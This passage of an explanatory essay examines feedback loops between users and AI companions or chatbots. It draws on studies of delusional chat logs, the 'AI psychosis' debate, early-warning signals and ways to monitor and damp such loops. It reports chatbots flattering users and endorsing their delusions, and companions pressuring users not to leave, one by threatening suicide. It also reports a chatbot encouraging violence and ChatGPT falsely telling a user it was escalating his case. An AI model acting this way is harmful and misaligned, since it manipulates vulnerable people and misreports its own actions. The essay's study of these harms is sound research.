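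Influence can also improve judgement. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people estimated what share of a set of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that always overestimated made people's estimates drift upwards, while an accurate one improved them. Both algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less. Someone in Ruth's position might also underestimate how much of her suspicion came from Wren.

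### Companions that resist being left

A user can end any loop by quitting, but some companions try to prevent this. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts. The interviews suggest how a companion might keep a user from leaving, but they cannot show how common such behaviour is or whether it works.

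Some companions pushed for a more intimate relationship. One on Character.AI nearly proposed marriage, and another climbed into the user's bed in a scene he had set up with separate rooms. Others asked for care. When a woman wished her companion good morning and told him she loved him, he kept asking whether she meant it, however often she reassured him. A student who mentioned being tired of studying was soon comforting his companion, which said it feared he would stop talking to it when life improved.

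Several users described companions that adapted to them. A Replika user said that her companion changed as it learned about her, which made it more endearing to her. She began to care about it and think about it when they were not talking. Another participant trusted her companion more after it praised her habit of giving up when things got hard, and she then asked for its judgement more often. By her account, each influenced the other, as she told it more about her life and it validated more of what she said. But both women were looking back, and neither could know how she would have felt about a companion that did not adapt.

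Leaving a companion could be difficult. The Replika user began to doubt her decision to delete the app after a farewell conversation. In the most extreme case, a companion threatened to kill itself if the user left. Chen and Hiniker interpret such behaviour as design that serves the companies' interests, and one participant found that arguments with her companion used up her free messages and led to a demand for payment. But the companion that threatened suicide was playing a character that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book. The threat may have come from that role rather than from any attempt by the company to keep the user.

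Pressure can also drive people away. That user ended the relationship and was afraid to start another, and six of the 16 relationships in all had ended by the time of the interviews. Several participants disliked their companions' jealousy or constant sexual advances, much as people in the month-long trial disliked the highest dose of warmth. One woman stayed, though, and dealt with her companion's jealousy by calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" when she talked to it.

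## What do chat logs from people who were harmed show?

No ethics board would approve an experiment designed to make people delusional, so researchers who study the worst outcomes have to use the conversations of people who have already been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people, which the users or their families had shared because they considered the experience psychologically harmful. Many of the participants came from the Human Line, the support group that James belonged to, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and two people account for nearly half of the messages. GPT-4o was the model for 81% of the messages where the model could be identified.

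One participant began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another showed a chatbot articles that argued against AI sentience. Its replies dismissed the articles and convinced the user that they had discovered a suppressed truth and were in danger because of it. Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

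### How a model labelled the messages

The team drew up 28 codes for message content, covering sycophancy, relationships, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each relevant code fitted. The researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the researchers and 0.566 between the model and the majority of researchers.

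Gemini missed very little but applied labels too freely, and the researchers rejected 39% of those they checked. Some kinds of label were much more reliable than others. The researchers confirmed 13 of 14 messages that Gemini had labelled as a chatbot claiming or implying sentience, and 11 of 12 that it had labelled as a chatbot expressing romantic interest. But they confirmed only 4 of 13 that it had labelled as a chatbot ascribing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

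Gemini labelled 65% of chatbot messages in the average log as praising, encouraging or reassuring the user, 37.5% as ascribing grand significance and 36% as summarising the user's own words back to them. Moore and colleagues put the share with any kind of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. The figure for praise is fairly reliable, since the researchers confirmed 15 of 18 such labels, but the figure for grand significance is probably much too high. We can't tell from either figure why these people came to harm, because the team had no logs from people who used the same chatbots without trouble. GPT-4o may have praised those users just as often.

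The chatbot also encouraged violence in response to a third of the 82 messages in which users expressed a wish to hurt somebody, and discouraged it in about 17% of cases. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge with her beside him. Only two participants wrote more than four such messages, so the percentages describe very few people.

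### Romance, sentience and long conversations

These logs are also some of the best available evidence on attachment. All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, and in 18 logs the chatbot repeatedly claimed or implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. However, users were less likely than usual to endorse a delusion at those moments.

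Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, were followed by more than twice as much conversation as other messages at the same relative position. Chatbot messages that claimed sentience were followed by over 50% more. These comparisons amount to comparing the total lengths of the conversations that contain the messages, because halfway through a 200-message conversation, 100 messages remain whatever anyone has just written. Romance might prolong conversations, long conversations might give romance time to develop, or some users might like both.

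### Four paths of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues used nearly the same set of messages to estimate how strongly each party influenced the other. They reduced every message to a yes or no: did it endorse a delusion? Each speaker's chance of a yes then depends on two stores of influence, one filled by the other speaker's delusional messages and one by the speaker's own:

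log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂

Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. Each β is the strength of one path, and each z is the influence that has built up along it. Every time the influenced speaker writes a message, z takes in any new delusional messages and then decays at a rate λ:

new z = e^(−λ) · (old z + number of new delusional messages)

An influence has a half-life of ln 2/λ messages, counting only those sent by the speaker who receives it. All four stores reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

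The table gives the team's estimates of the average strengths and half-lives. The fourth column, calculated from those estimates, shows how a first delusional message changes the chance that the influenced speaker's next message is delusional. The last column is the average influence on each path across the logs, in log-odds.

| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life | Effect on the next message | Average influence |
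|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 7% → 21% | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 5% → 8% | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 7% → 17% | 1.09 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 5% → 10% | 0.39 |

In the team's equation, the user's influence, with a strength of 5.68, raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional from 7% to 21%. The 7% corresponds to the chatbot's baseline log-odds of −2.57. An influence decays once before it first acts, so only e^(−1.51), or 22%, of the user's influence is left by the next reply. That adds about 1.25 to the log-odds, whereas adding the full 5.68 would raise the chance to 96%.

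The user's influence on the chatbot starts out stronger but fades faster. The two influences are equal after t turns, where

5.68·e^(−1.51t) = 1.25·e^(−0.86t)

so t = ln(5.68/1.25)/(1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3. From the third message onwards, the chatbot's influence on the user is the larger of the two. By then there is little left of either, since a delusional reply raises the chance of a delusional message from the user three messages later only from 4.8% to 5.3%. If the effects of a single message on all later ones are added up, the user still influences the chatbot more, by 1.6 to 0.9 in log-odds. The chatbots' average influence came out higher largely because they endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages and users in only 15% of theirs. The uncertainty around the two averages is wide enough that their order could be chance.

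The chatbot's influence on itself is much clearer. In a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier endorsements had multiplied the odds of another endorsement by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues compare this to a flywheel, and they point out that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies seems to matter more than sycophancy, which public discussion has blamed. Persona drift like Solara's would produce this pattern, because after twenty messages from a mystical scribe, the most natural continuation is another message in the same voice.

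### Does this amount to runaway?

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, the team fitted the model again without that influence, so that chatbots echoed users' delusions but had no effect on the users. The full model fitted better by χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, one for each quantity removed from the model. A difference that large is practically impossible by chance.

On average, the two-way model assigned about 0.8% more probability to each user message than the one-way model did. The large χ² does not mean that the influence was large, because with 180,921 user messages, even a weak influence would produce one.

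A user and a chatbot can also influence each other without a loop gain above one. Mehta and colleagues did not calculate a gain, but their average coefficients give a rough estimate. At the rates of delusional messages in the logs, about a third of a lasting change in the user's rate would return to the user through the chatbot. Without random variation, an average pair would settle at delusions in about 12% of the chatbot's messages and 6% of the user's, even if every message had been delusional at first.

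The chatbot's influence on itself varied between participants, though. If it is one standard deviation above average, at 1.65 instead of 1.25, the same equations have two stable states. In one, the chatbot endorses delusions in about 18% of its messages, and in the other in more than 90%. This resembles the tipping point in Ruth and Wren's model, but here the user matters little, since the higher state remains, at around 90%, even if the chatbot has no influence on the user. A chatbot in that state is repeating itself, which isn't mutual escalation unless the user changes too.

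In the model, starting a new conversation would free the companion from the delusion, but a real companion might carry it over in its memory profile. Because the model leaves this out, it can't measure what continuous personalization adds. The yes-or-no labels also don't measure how bold a claim is. A user who moves from "the AI may be conscious" to "I must free it" is labeled as endorsing a delusion both times.

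### Prediction is not proof of cause

The team's inference relies on an idea from the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if the past of both series predicts the second better than the second's own past does alone. A cause should pass this test, but an early sign of the real cause can pass it too.

Suppose Ruth writes, "I think I know why my sister hasn't called," and the labelling model doesn't mark the message as delusional. Wren picks up the hint and replies that the sister may be turning the family against Ruth, and Ruth says so openly in her next message. Wren's reply predicts that message better than Ruth's previous one did, so the analysis attributes an influence to Wren, even though Ruth may have believed it all along. The labelling could also create a false appearance of influence, because the model read the three preceding messages as well. If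 Ruth had answered only "exactly", a delusional reply just before it could have made that word look like an endorsement.

If a user and a chatbot spend an evening on a theory of telepathy, both will keep sending delusional messages for as long as the subject lasts, even if no message makes the next more likely. This persistence can look like self-influence. Randomly choosing the tone of the chatbot's replies would help to separate the two explanations. The simulation in which GPT-5's more cautious replies reversed the users' trend is therefore a useful complement to the chat logs, despite the weaknesses of simulated users.

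The team also left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so it could not see how often the same coupling occurs without delusion. Ten of the 19 people mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the models used by the other eight are unknown. The paths might be stronger or different in companion apps, which often encourage romance from the start.

### Would the delusions have developed anyway?

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations. People with psychosis have had delusions about the technology of their day for more than two centuries. In 1810 a physician described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an air loom was influencing him. Later patients believed that radios and televisions were sending them messages. On the rival account, chatbots have merely replaced these machines, and the people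 in the logs would have become delusional anyway.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard who specialises in psychosis, finds this plausible for many cases. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he describes a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. Torous also notes that press reports can leave out a family history of schizophrenia. He adds that people who use chatbots all night lose sleep and time with other people, which can trigger psychosis in someone genetically predisposed to it.

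But he thinks the comparison with television breaks down at one point. A psychiatrist can tell a patient convincingly that the television is not talking to him. A chatbot does talk to him, and may agree. With colleagues, Torous distinguishes four roles that a chatbot can play:

- A catalyst sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis.
- An amplifier worsens symptoms that already exist.
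- A co-author helps to develop a story that moves the person towards risky action.
- An object is only what the delusion is about.

The rival account best fits the last role, in which the chatbot is only an object. An object has no influence on the user, so b is zero and there is no loop. The amplifier role is compatible with both accounts, since an illness can begin on its own and still get worse through the conversations. The co-author role comes closest to escalation, because the story changes as the user and the chatbot both add to it.

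Case reports rarely establish which role a chatbot played. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with a dead relative. The chatbot may have been a catalyst, but she was also taking stimulant medication and had gone 36 hours without sleep. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose phone held three months of chatbot messages, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at the hospital with a fever and total insomnia, so physical illness may have contributed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. The chatbot probably didn't start it, but its replies supported his delusions and contradicted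 his doctors' advice.

A loop can operate alongside other causes. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to invent facts. In the model of Ruth and Wren, for example, lost sleep could raise a, the persistence of her suspicion, and with it the gain. The 26-year-old might have stayed well on the medication if she had not used the chatbot, or even with the chatbot if she had slept well. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported her case, describes a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. He is part of a UCSF and Stanford study that pairs chat logs with clinical data, which could show whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms.

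### How common are such episodes?

When news reports about chatbots and psychosis multiplied, Torous expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, clinicians did notice more patients with delusions involving AI, and they searched the hospital's records to count them. Bergson and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* that 215,712 people received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The team linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them, or 0.013%. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no sign of chatbot use in their records.

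The study covers one hospital, and its figure is a share of all mental health patients, most of whom do not have psychosis. The figure also depends on clinicians having asked about chatbots and recorded the answer, so the true number may be considerably higher. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) gives more detail on the 28 patients. Raters judged that the chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of cases, an object in 21%, and rarely a catalyst. It was the first episode of psychosis for 61% of the patients, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it.

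The high share of first episodes is consistent with both accounts. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, so the illness may lead them to a chatbot, whose replies could then make it worse. The timing is also ambiguous. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this to that model's sycophancy. But more than half of the study period came after the release, chatbots were gaining users throughout, and clinicians had more reason to ask about them by the end of the period.

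A review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which Moore and colleagues cite, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. Clinical records leave out people who never see a doctor, but companies can look at all their users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

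OpenAI's figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, because people with psychosis also use chatbots, and some would show signs of it in their messages even if the replies had no effect on them. The hospital and company figures are therefore consistent with anything from a few tragedies to a modest worsening in a great many people. They are also consistent with a gain well below one for most users. They don't give the share of users whose gain is above one, and nobody has yet followed a representative group closely enough to measure it.

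### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Cases are hard to count partly because the usual name for them, "AI psychosis", covers too much. It is a media label, not a diagnosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) criticises one academic definition that includes any psychological symptom that begins or worsens after intense chatbot use. An anxious person who slept worse after long chats would meet that definition even if their grasp of reality were intact. Falling in love with a chatbot isn't psychosis either, and may be a predictable response to a product built to invite affection.

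Nielsen and Osler argue that grouping cases by the subject of the belief is no better. A belief that the neighbours are spying, or that a chatbot is divine, can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. The term "AI-induced psychosis" also presents one influence among several as the cause, which they compare to speaking of "job loss psychosis". They doubt that *folie à deux* fits either, since in the original sense a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone else, and a chatbot does not have psychosis.

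Other researchers have chosen narrower terms. Moore and colleagues write of "AI delusions", which names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. Sarma's group prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because it does not assert a cause. Torous would ask whether the AI was the catalyst, rather than whether a case is AI psychosis. He worries that people now apply the label to any case involving AI, which makes it harder to notice the people for whom a chatbot may really have been the cause.

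Nielsen and Osler themselves see a reason to keep the term, because it is memorable and draws attention to companies that release persuasive products with little regulation. But they doubt that public pressure achieves much when agreeable chatbots are good for business. After an outcry over sycophancy, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable with GPT-5. Users complained that it had become cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again.

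## How could a runaway loop be recognised early?

Chat logs show escalation after somebody has come to harm. A runaway loop is harder to recognise early, because a user and companion who will escalate can look almost the same as a pair who will settle for the first 20 sessions.

The model of Ruth and Wren predicts several signs. Once a runaway loop is under way, Ruth's suspicion and Wren's support both grow by the same percentage each session (2.8% in the example with a gain of 2), whichever of them started the rise. Each party's past behaviour helps predict the other's next step, as in the paths of influence fitted to the chat logs. Changes last longer because part of each change keeps coming back. Topics should also narrow, although the two-number model leaves them out. If Wren keeps asking about the sister and Ruth keeps bringing material about her, other subjects get less time. Stopping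 either party from adapting should slow the rise in both.

Other patterns produce most of these signs too. The table covers an outside cause (such as Ruth losing her clients), one-way drift (in which only one party influences the other) and a relationship that deepens and then settles.

| Sign of a runaway loop | Outside cause | One-way drift | Healthy deepening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties' measures rise | Yes, if the companion mirrors the user | Yes, if the other party follows | Yes, but the steps get smaller |
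| Each party's past helps predict the other's next step | Yes, if the measures miss early hints of the cause | In one direction only | Yes |
| Topics narrow | Yes, if the cause dominates the user's life | Yes, if the drifting party keeps returning to one subject | Possibly, though shared topics may also widen |
| Changes last longer | Yes, if illness or lost sleep slows the user's recovery | Yes, if one party's own persistence has risen | Yes, to a lesser degree |
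| Stopping one party's adaptation slows both | No | Only if that party was the source | Yes |

The last sign is the most informative, but somebody has to intervene to see it. It still cannot distinguish a runaway loop from a healthy relationship, because the influence is mutual in both and only the size of the gain differs. A measure with a ceiling, such as a certainty rating from 0 to 100, can hide that difference because it levels off in both cases.

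### Slow recovery near a tipping point

A warning might come before any lasting rise, from the speed at which the pair recovers from small disturbances such as one unanswered text. In the model, the slowest-fading part of a disturbance shrinks each session by the factor

λ = [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4·b·e)] / 2

This factor reaches one exactly when the loop gain does. Without Wren, Ruth's extra suspicion halves about every 7 sessions. With Wren in the loop, a = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the halving time eventually becomes about 18 sessions at a gain of 0.5, 49 at 0.8 and 101 at 0.9. Researchers call this slower recovery as the gain approaches one "critical slowing down".

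An early sign is that ordinary fluctuations grow larger and last longer as the loop strengthens. Suppose small random events disturb Ruth's suspicion every day. Its autocorrelation, which measures how closely each session's value resembles the previous one, is 0.90 without Wren, 0.94 at a gain of 0.5 and 0.985 at a gain of 0.9. Compared with its level without Wren, its variance is 1.6 times as large at a gain of 0.5 and 6.7 times as large at 0.9.

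These signs are hard to interpret in one person. After 100 sessions, an estimate of an autocorrelation near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04, as large as the difference in autocorrelation between no loop and a loop with a gain of 0.5. Slow recovery also has other causes. If poor sleep raised Ruth's own persistence from 0.9 to 0.962, her suspicion would fade just as slowly without a loop.

Some runaways would give no warning. An update that lengthened Wren's memory overnight, raising d from 0.8 to 0.95, would make the gain jump from 0.5 to 2. A bad enough quarrel could push a stable pair past a tipping point in one evening. In the earlier example where Wren responds only to suspicion above 5 units, small disturbances fade at the usual speed right up to that threshold.

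### The record in mood disorders

Psychiatric researchers have looked for these signals in people for more than a decade. *Critical slowing down as early warning* (2014) found support, in people's records of their own emotions, for the idea that mood can have alternative stable states with tipping points between them. If so, rising autocorrelation and variance in mood might be detectable before a depression begins.

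Later studies that followed individuals over time were mostly disappointing. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine of them, in which people rated their feelings between one and ten times a day. Early warning signals did not appear before most of the changes in symptoms, but appeared in around a quarter of the people whose symptoms never changed abruptly. Among young adults at risk, they preceded 36% of transitions towards worse mental health. One study of recurrent depression found none before relapses.

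In *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, 37 people who were coming off antidepressants recorded their moods an average of 524 times each. Early warning signals preceded a return of depression in only 32.9% of cases, but people whose depression returned showed more than three times as many signals as people who stayed well. Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022) found a similarly modest benefit in 20 patients in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*. When autocorrelation rose, the probability of an approaching manic or depressive episode increased from 32–36% to 46–48%, but the absence of a rise didn't indicate that an episode was unlikely.

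This record has two possible explanations. Perhaps most changes in mental health don't involve a gradual loss of stability. Helmich and colleagues list the same exceptions that the model of Ruth and Wren produces, including abrupt changes in conditions and large shocks. Or the studies may have used unsuitable methods. Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology*, point out that the theory requires the person to start from a stable resting point and the signals to appear shortly before the change, in the variables that are losing stability. Many studies did not meet these conditions. A company that monitors companions would have the same problem, because it couldn't know in advance which users meet them. For instance, someone who alternates between weeks of heavy reliance and weeks of distance has no stable resting point.

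A simpler signal, a rise in restlessness above the person's own earlier level, did better. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, Smit and Snippe (2023) detected such a rise in 68.3% of people whose depressive symptoms returned and 26.3% of the comparison group. For a companion, the equivalent might be a rise in the user's hours of use or certainty above their usual level. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* develops versions of this method that allow for a person's circumstances, which might help avoid a false alarm in a week when Ruth's sister really had behaved badly.

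Accurate predictions in a study may not help anyone in practice. *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* reports that observational studies have used phone data to predict new episodes of bipolar disorder with over 95% accuracy, but every randomised trial that used such data to predict and prevent episodes has failed. These studies all tracked moods, and a false belief or an attachment to a companion may develop quite differently.

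### Tests that change one side

A researcher who can alter the companion can test for a loop without waiting for a disturbance. The easiest way is to replay a real history while changing what the model can read. Pulipaka and colleagues did this by disabling stored memories. Moore and colleagues replayed 589 histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions, varying how much of the conversation came before each test message. With 350 more earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of relationship-related ones, such as declarations of romantic affection, by about 6. These increases remained after the team allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the conversation.

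Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has used a similar test to see whether newer models can recover from a conversation that has gone wrong. It took older conversations that users had submitted as feedback and had new models continue them from the middle. When the earlier model might have been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental-health struggles, Opus 4.5 reached 91%. Anthropic attributes part of the difficulty to a model treating the earlier replies as its own and tending to stay consistent with them. This fits the chat logs, in which chatbots' earlier messages strongly influenced their later ones.

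Replays measure only how the companion responds to the user. Shimgekar and colleagues instead used simulated users, which could respond when the chatbot became more cautious.

A developer could also send the same message each week to two copies of Wren, one with Ruth's memory profile and one without, and score how strongly each reply supports suspicion. The message might be "My sister hasn't answered my text." The gap between the scores is an estimate of c. Jain and colleagues ran this comparison once with students' histories, but repeating it in a live product is still a proposal. The weekly scores would show whether Wren's replies were changing and how fast. However, a widening gap could still be one-way drift rather than a loop, and the test would not measure b, Wren's influence on Ruth.

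Another proposal is to use randomised pauses, which would take account of the user's side of the loop. Researchers could pick some users at random and freeze their companions' adaptation for 20 sessions. The table shows what the model predicts if the pause begins at session 20 and holds Wren's support at the level it has reached.

| | Suspicion at session 20 | Session 40, no pause | Session 40, with pause |
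|---|---|---|---|
| Pair that settles (gain 0.5) | 11.3 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| Pair that runs away (gain 2) | 13.4 | 30.8 | 19.3 |

The pause lowers Ruth's suspicion by 1.8 units in the first pair and 11.5 in the second. If an outside cause alone were driving her suspicion, the pause would not change it.

Nobody can observe the same evening with and without a pause, so such a trial has to compare groups. Averages could again hide the users who matter. If 5 users in 100 had a gain of 2 and the rest 0.5, the average effect would be 2.3 units instead of 1.8. Researchers would need to look for a few very large effects, perhaps by pausing the same person's companion several times at random. They would also have to keep people from noticing the pauses. If Ruth's companion suddenly forgot this week's news, she might talk to it less simply because she was annoyed. Researchers could reduce this problem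 by freezing the companion's tone and opinions while letting the memory profile record new facts.

The longest test would give some people a companion that adapts and others a fixed one. Kirk and colleagues came close in their month-long trial, which randomly assigned whether companions had memory, but the steering vector kept companions with and without memory near a set level of warmth. A full version would let one group's companions adapt freely. The best control might be a companion that adapts to somebody else, so that both groups' companions change but only one group is in a feedback loop with its companions.

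### Finding a thousand users in a million

Suppose 1,000 of a company's million users are in a runaway loop, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector correctly flags 900 users and misses 100, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 users who aren't in a loop. Although the detector sounds very accurate, only about one in 12 of the users it flags is in a runaway loop.

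The signals from psychiatry would do much worse. At the rates Smit and Snippe found for restlessness, the company would flag 683 true cases and about 263,000 false ones, or one true case in every 386 people flagged. A second check on everyone flagged by the example's detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the detector's. With the same error rates, it would leave 810 true cases and about 100 false ones. But the two could easily make the same mistake, for example by flagging a novelist who spends her evenings drafting a paranoid narrator.

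OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting such conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of users' messages. It is also uncertain how ChatGPT should respond. When clinicians judged whether its replies to such conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

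A pattern across many replies should be more informative than a single one. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a detector they built for eight risky chatbot behaviours, including claims of consciousness, promises of unconditional agreement and pleas for the user to stay. A classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model checks them. On examples labelled by a person, 86% of the detector's flags were correct on average across the eight behaviours, and it found 76% of the cases. It flagged 1.5% of replies in a broad sample of ordinary conversations. If those flags were spread randomly across replies, 78% of ordinary users would have at least one after 100 replies, so a single flag is very weak evidence of a runaway loop.

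In the conversations of people who had experienced delusions, the detector flagged 14.9% of replies, and the flags clustered. After a flagged reply, the next one was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to get the same flag, depending on the behaviour. This supports counting flags over time, but it isn't evidence of a loop. If all the flags fell at random within a tenth of conversations, a reply after a flagged one would be ten times as likely as usual to be flagged, even if no reply influenced the next.

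Companion apps are harder to monitor than general-purpose chatbots because so much of the conversation is role-play. Akpinar and colleagues also tested 7,637 replies from Replika. Used alone, the language model flagged 26.7% of them for claiming a physical body, and most of those contained narrated actions, such as a hug between asterisks. Such a hug could be a false claim or harmless fiction, depending on what the user believes, which the detector does not measure.

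### What developers look for, and who gets to look

Developers' public statements have shifted their focus from single messages towards whole conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. The chatbot might point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer the safeguards should have prevented. The company said it was also researching how to keep the safeguards working across separate conversations.

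OpenAI may already have had some of the tools needed to recognise a runaway loop when Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, spent nearly a month in May 2025 believing that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words of his transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation inside the company. One case can't show how often the same tools would flag harmless conversations, but it suggests that the missing step was acting on repeated flags.

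OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described a system that connects separate conversations. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that in difficult test cases spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

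This system covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Anthropic's classifier scans active conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm and triggers a banner with sources of help. A user like Micky Small, who was waiting for a soulmate on a beach, might never have set off either. OpenAI also estimates how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or heightened attachment in a given week, but that count doesn't show whether any one person is getting steadily worse.

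Tracking a user over time means keeping a record of their mental state. Moore and colleagues recommend filters that detect harmful conversations but, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. Akpinar and colleagues propose scoring only the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results, deleting them when they are no longer needed and never using them to judge a particular user.

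With those limits, a detector can't tell whether the user is changing, because it never examines the user's side of the conversation. It can still reveal some of what the user said, since chatbots often repeat what people have told them. The weekly comparison between a fresh and an adapted companion would expose less. A program could run it with the stored profile and a standard message, then keep only the two scores, without anyone reading Ruth's conversations.

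How intrusive detection is also depends on who sees a flag. OpenAI said in 2025 that a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others and may refer an imminent threat to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. If users expect a flag to reach another person, some will stop confiding what the detector needs, and those who are already suspicious may be the first to stop.

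## What can damp the loop?

A flag is useful only if somebody can then slow the loop. In the model of Ruth and Wren, a measure can change four numbers: Wren's persistence (d), Wren's response to Ruth (e), Wren's influence on her (b) and the persistence of her own suspicion (a). The table starts with the pair whose gain is 2 and changes one number at a time, by just enough to lower the gain to 0.5. The middle columns show where the pair settles under a steady push of 1. The last column shows how long a disturbance eventually takes to halve.

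| Change | Ruth's suspicion | Wren's support | Sessions to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren forgets faster (d from 0.95 to 0.8) | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Wren responds less to Ruth (e from 0.1 to 0.025) | 20 | 10 | 36 |
| Ruth gives Wren less weight (b from 0.1 to 0.025) | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Ruth recovers faster (a from 0.9 to 0.6) | 5 | 10 | 29 |

Any of these changes stops the runaway, but their other effects differ. Shortening Wren's memory clears a disturbance twice as fast as weakening either influence. If Ruth recovers faster, whatever triggered her suspicion also affects her less, so she settles at a quarter of the suspicion. If she only gives Wren's replies less weight, Wren stays four times as one-sided as in the other cases, and the runaway can resume as soon as she trusts it again.

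### Storing less of the user's opinion

Most of the evidence on persistence concerns what a memory system stores. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MIST from 598 questions on science, medicine and moral dilemmas. For each question, language models wrote a short conversation in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. The researchers then asked five models the question, giving them either the whole conversation or what one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer.

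When given the whole conversation, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral dilemmas. When given extracted memories, it switched on 18.1% (Zep), 34.3% (MemOS) or 41.2% (Mem0). On science and medicine questions, every rate stayed below 4%. People presumably bring a companion more moral dilemmas than exam questions, so the rates for moral dilemmas are more relevant here.

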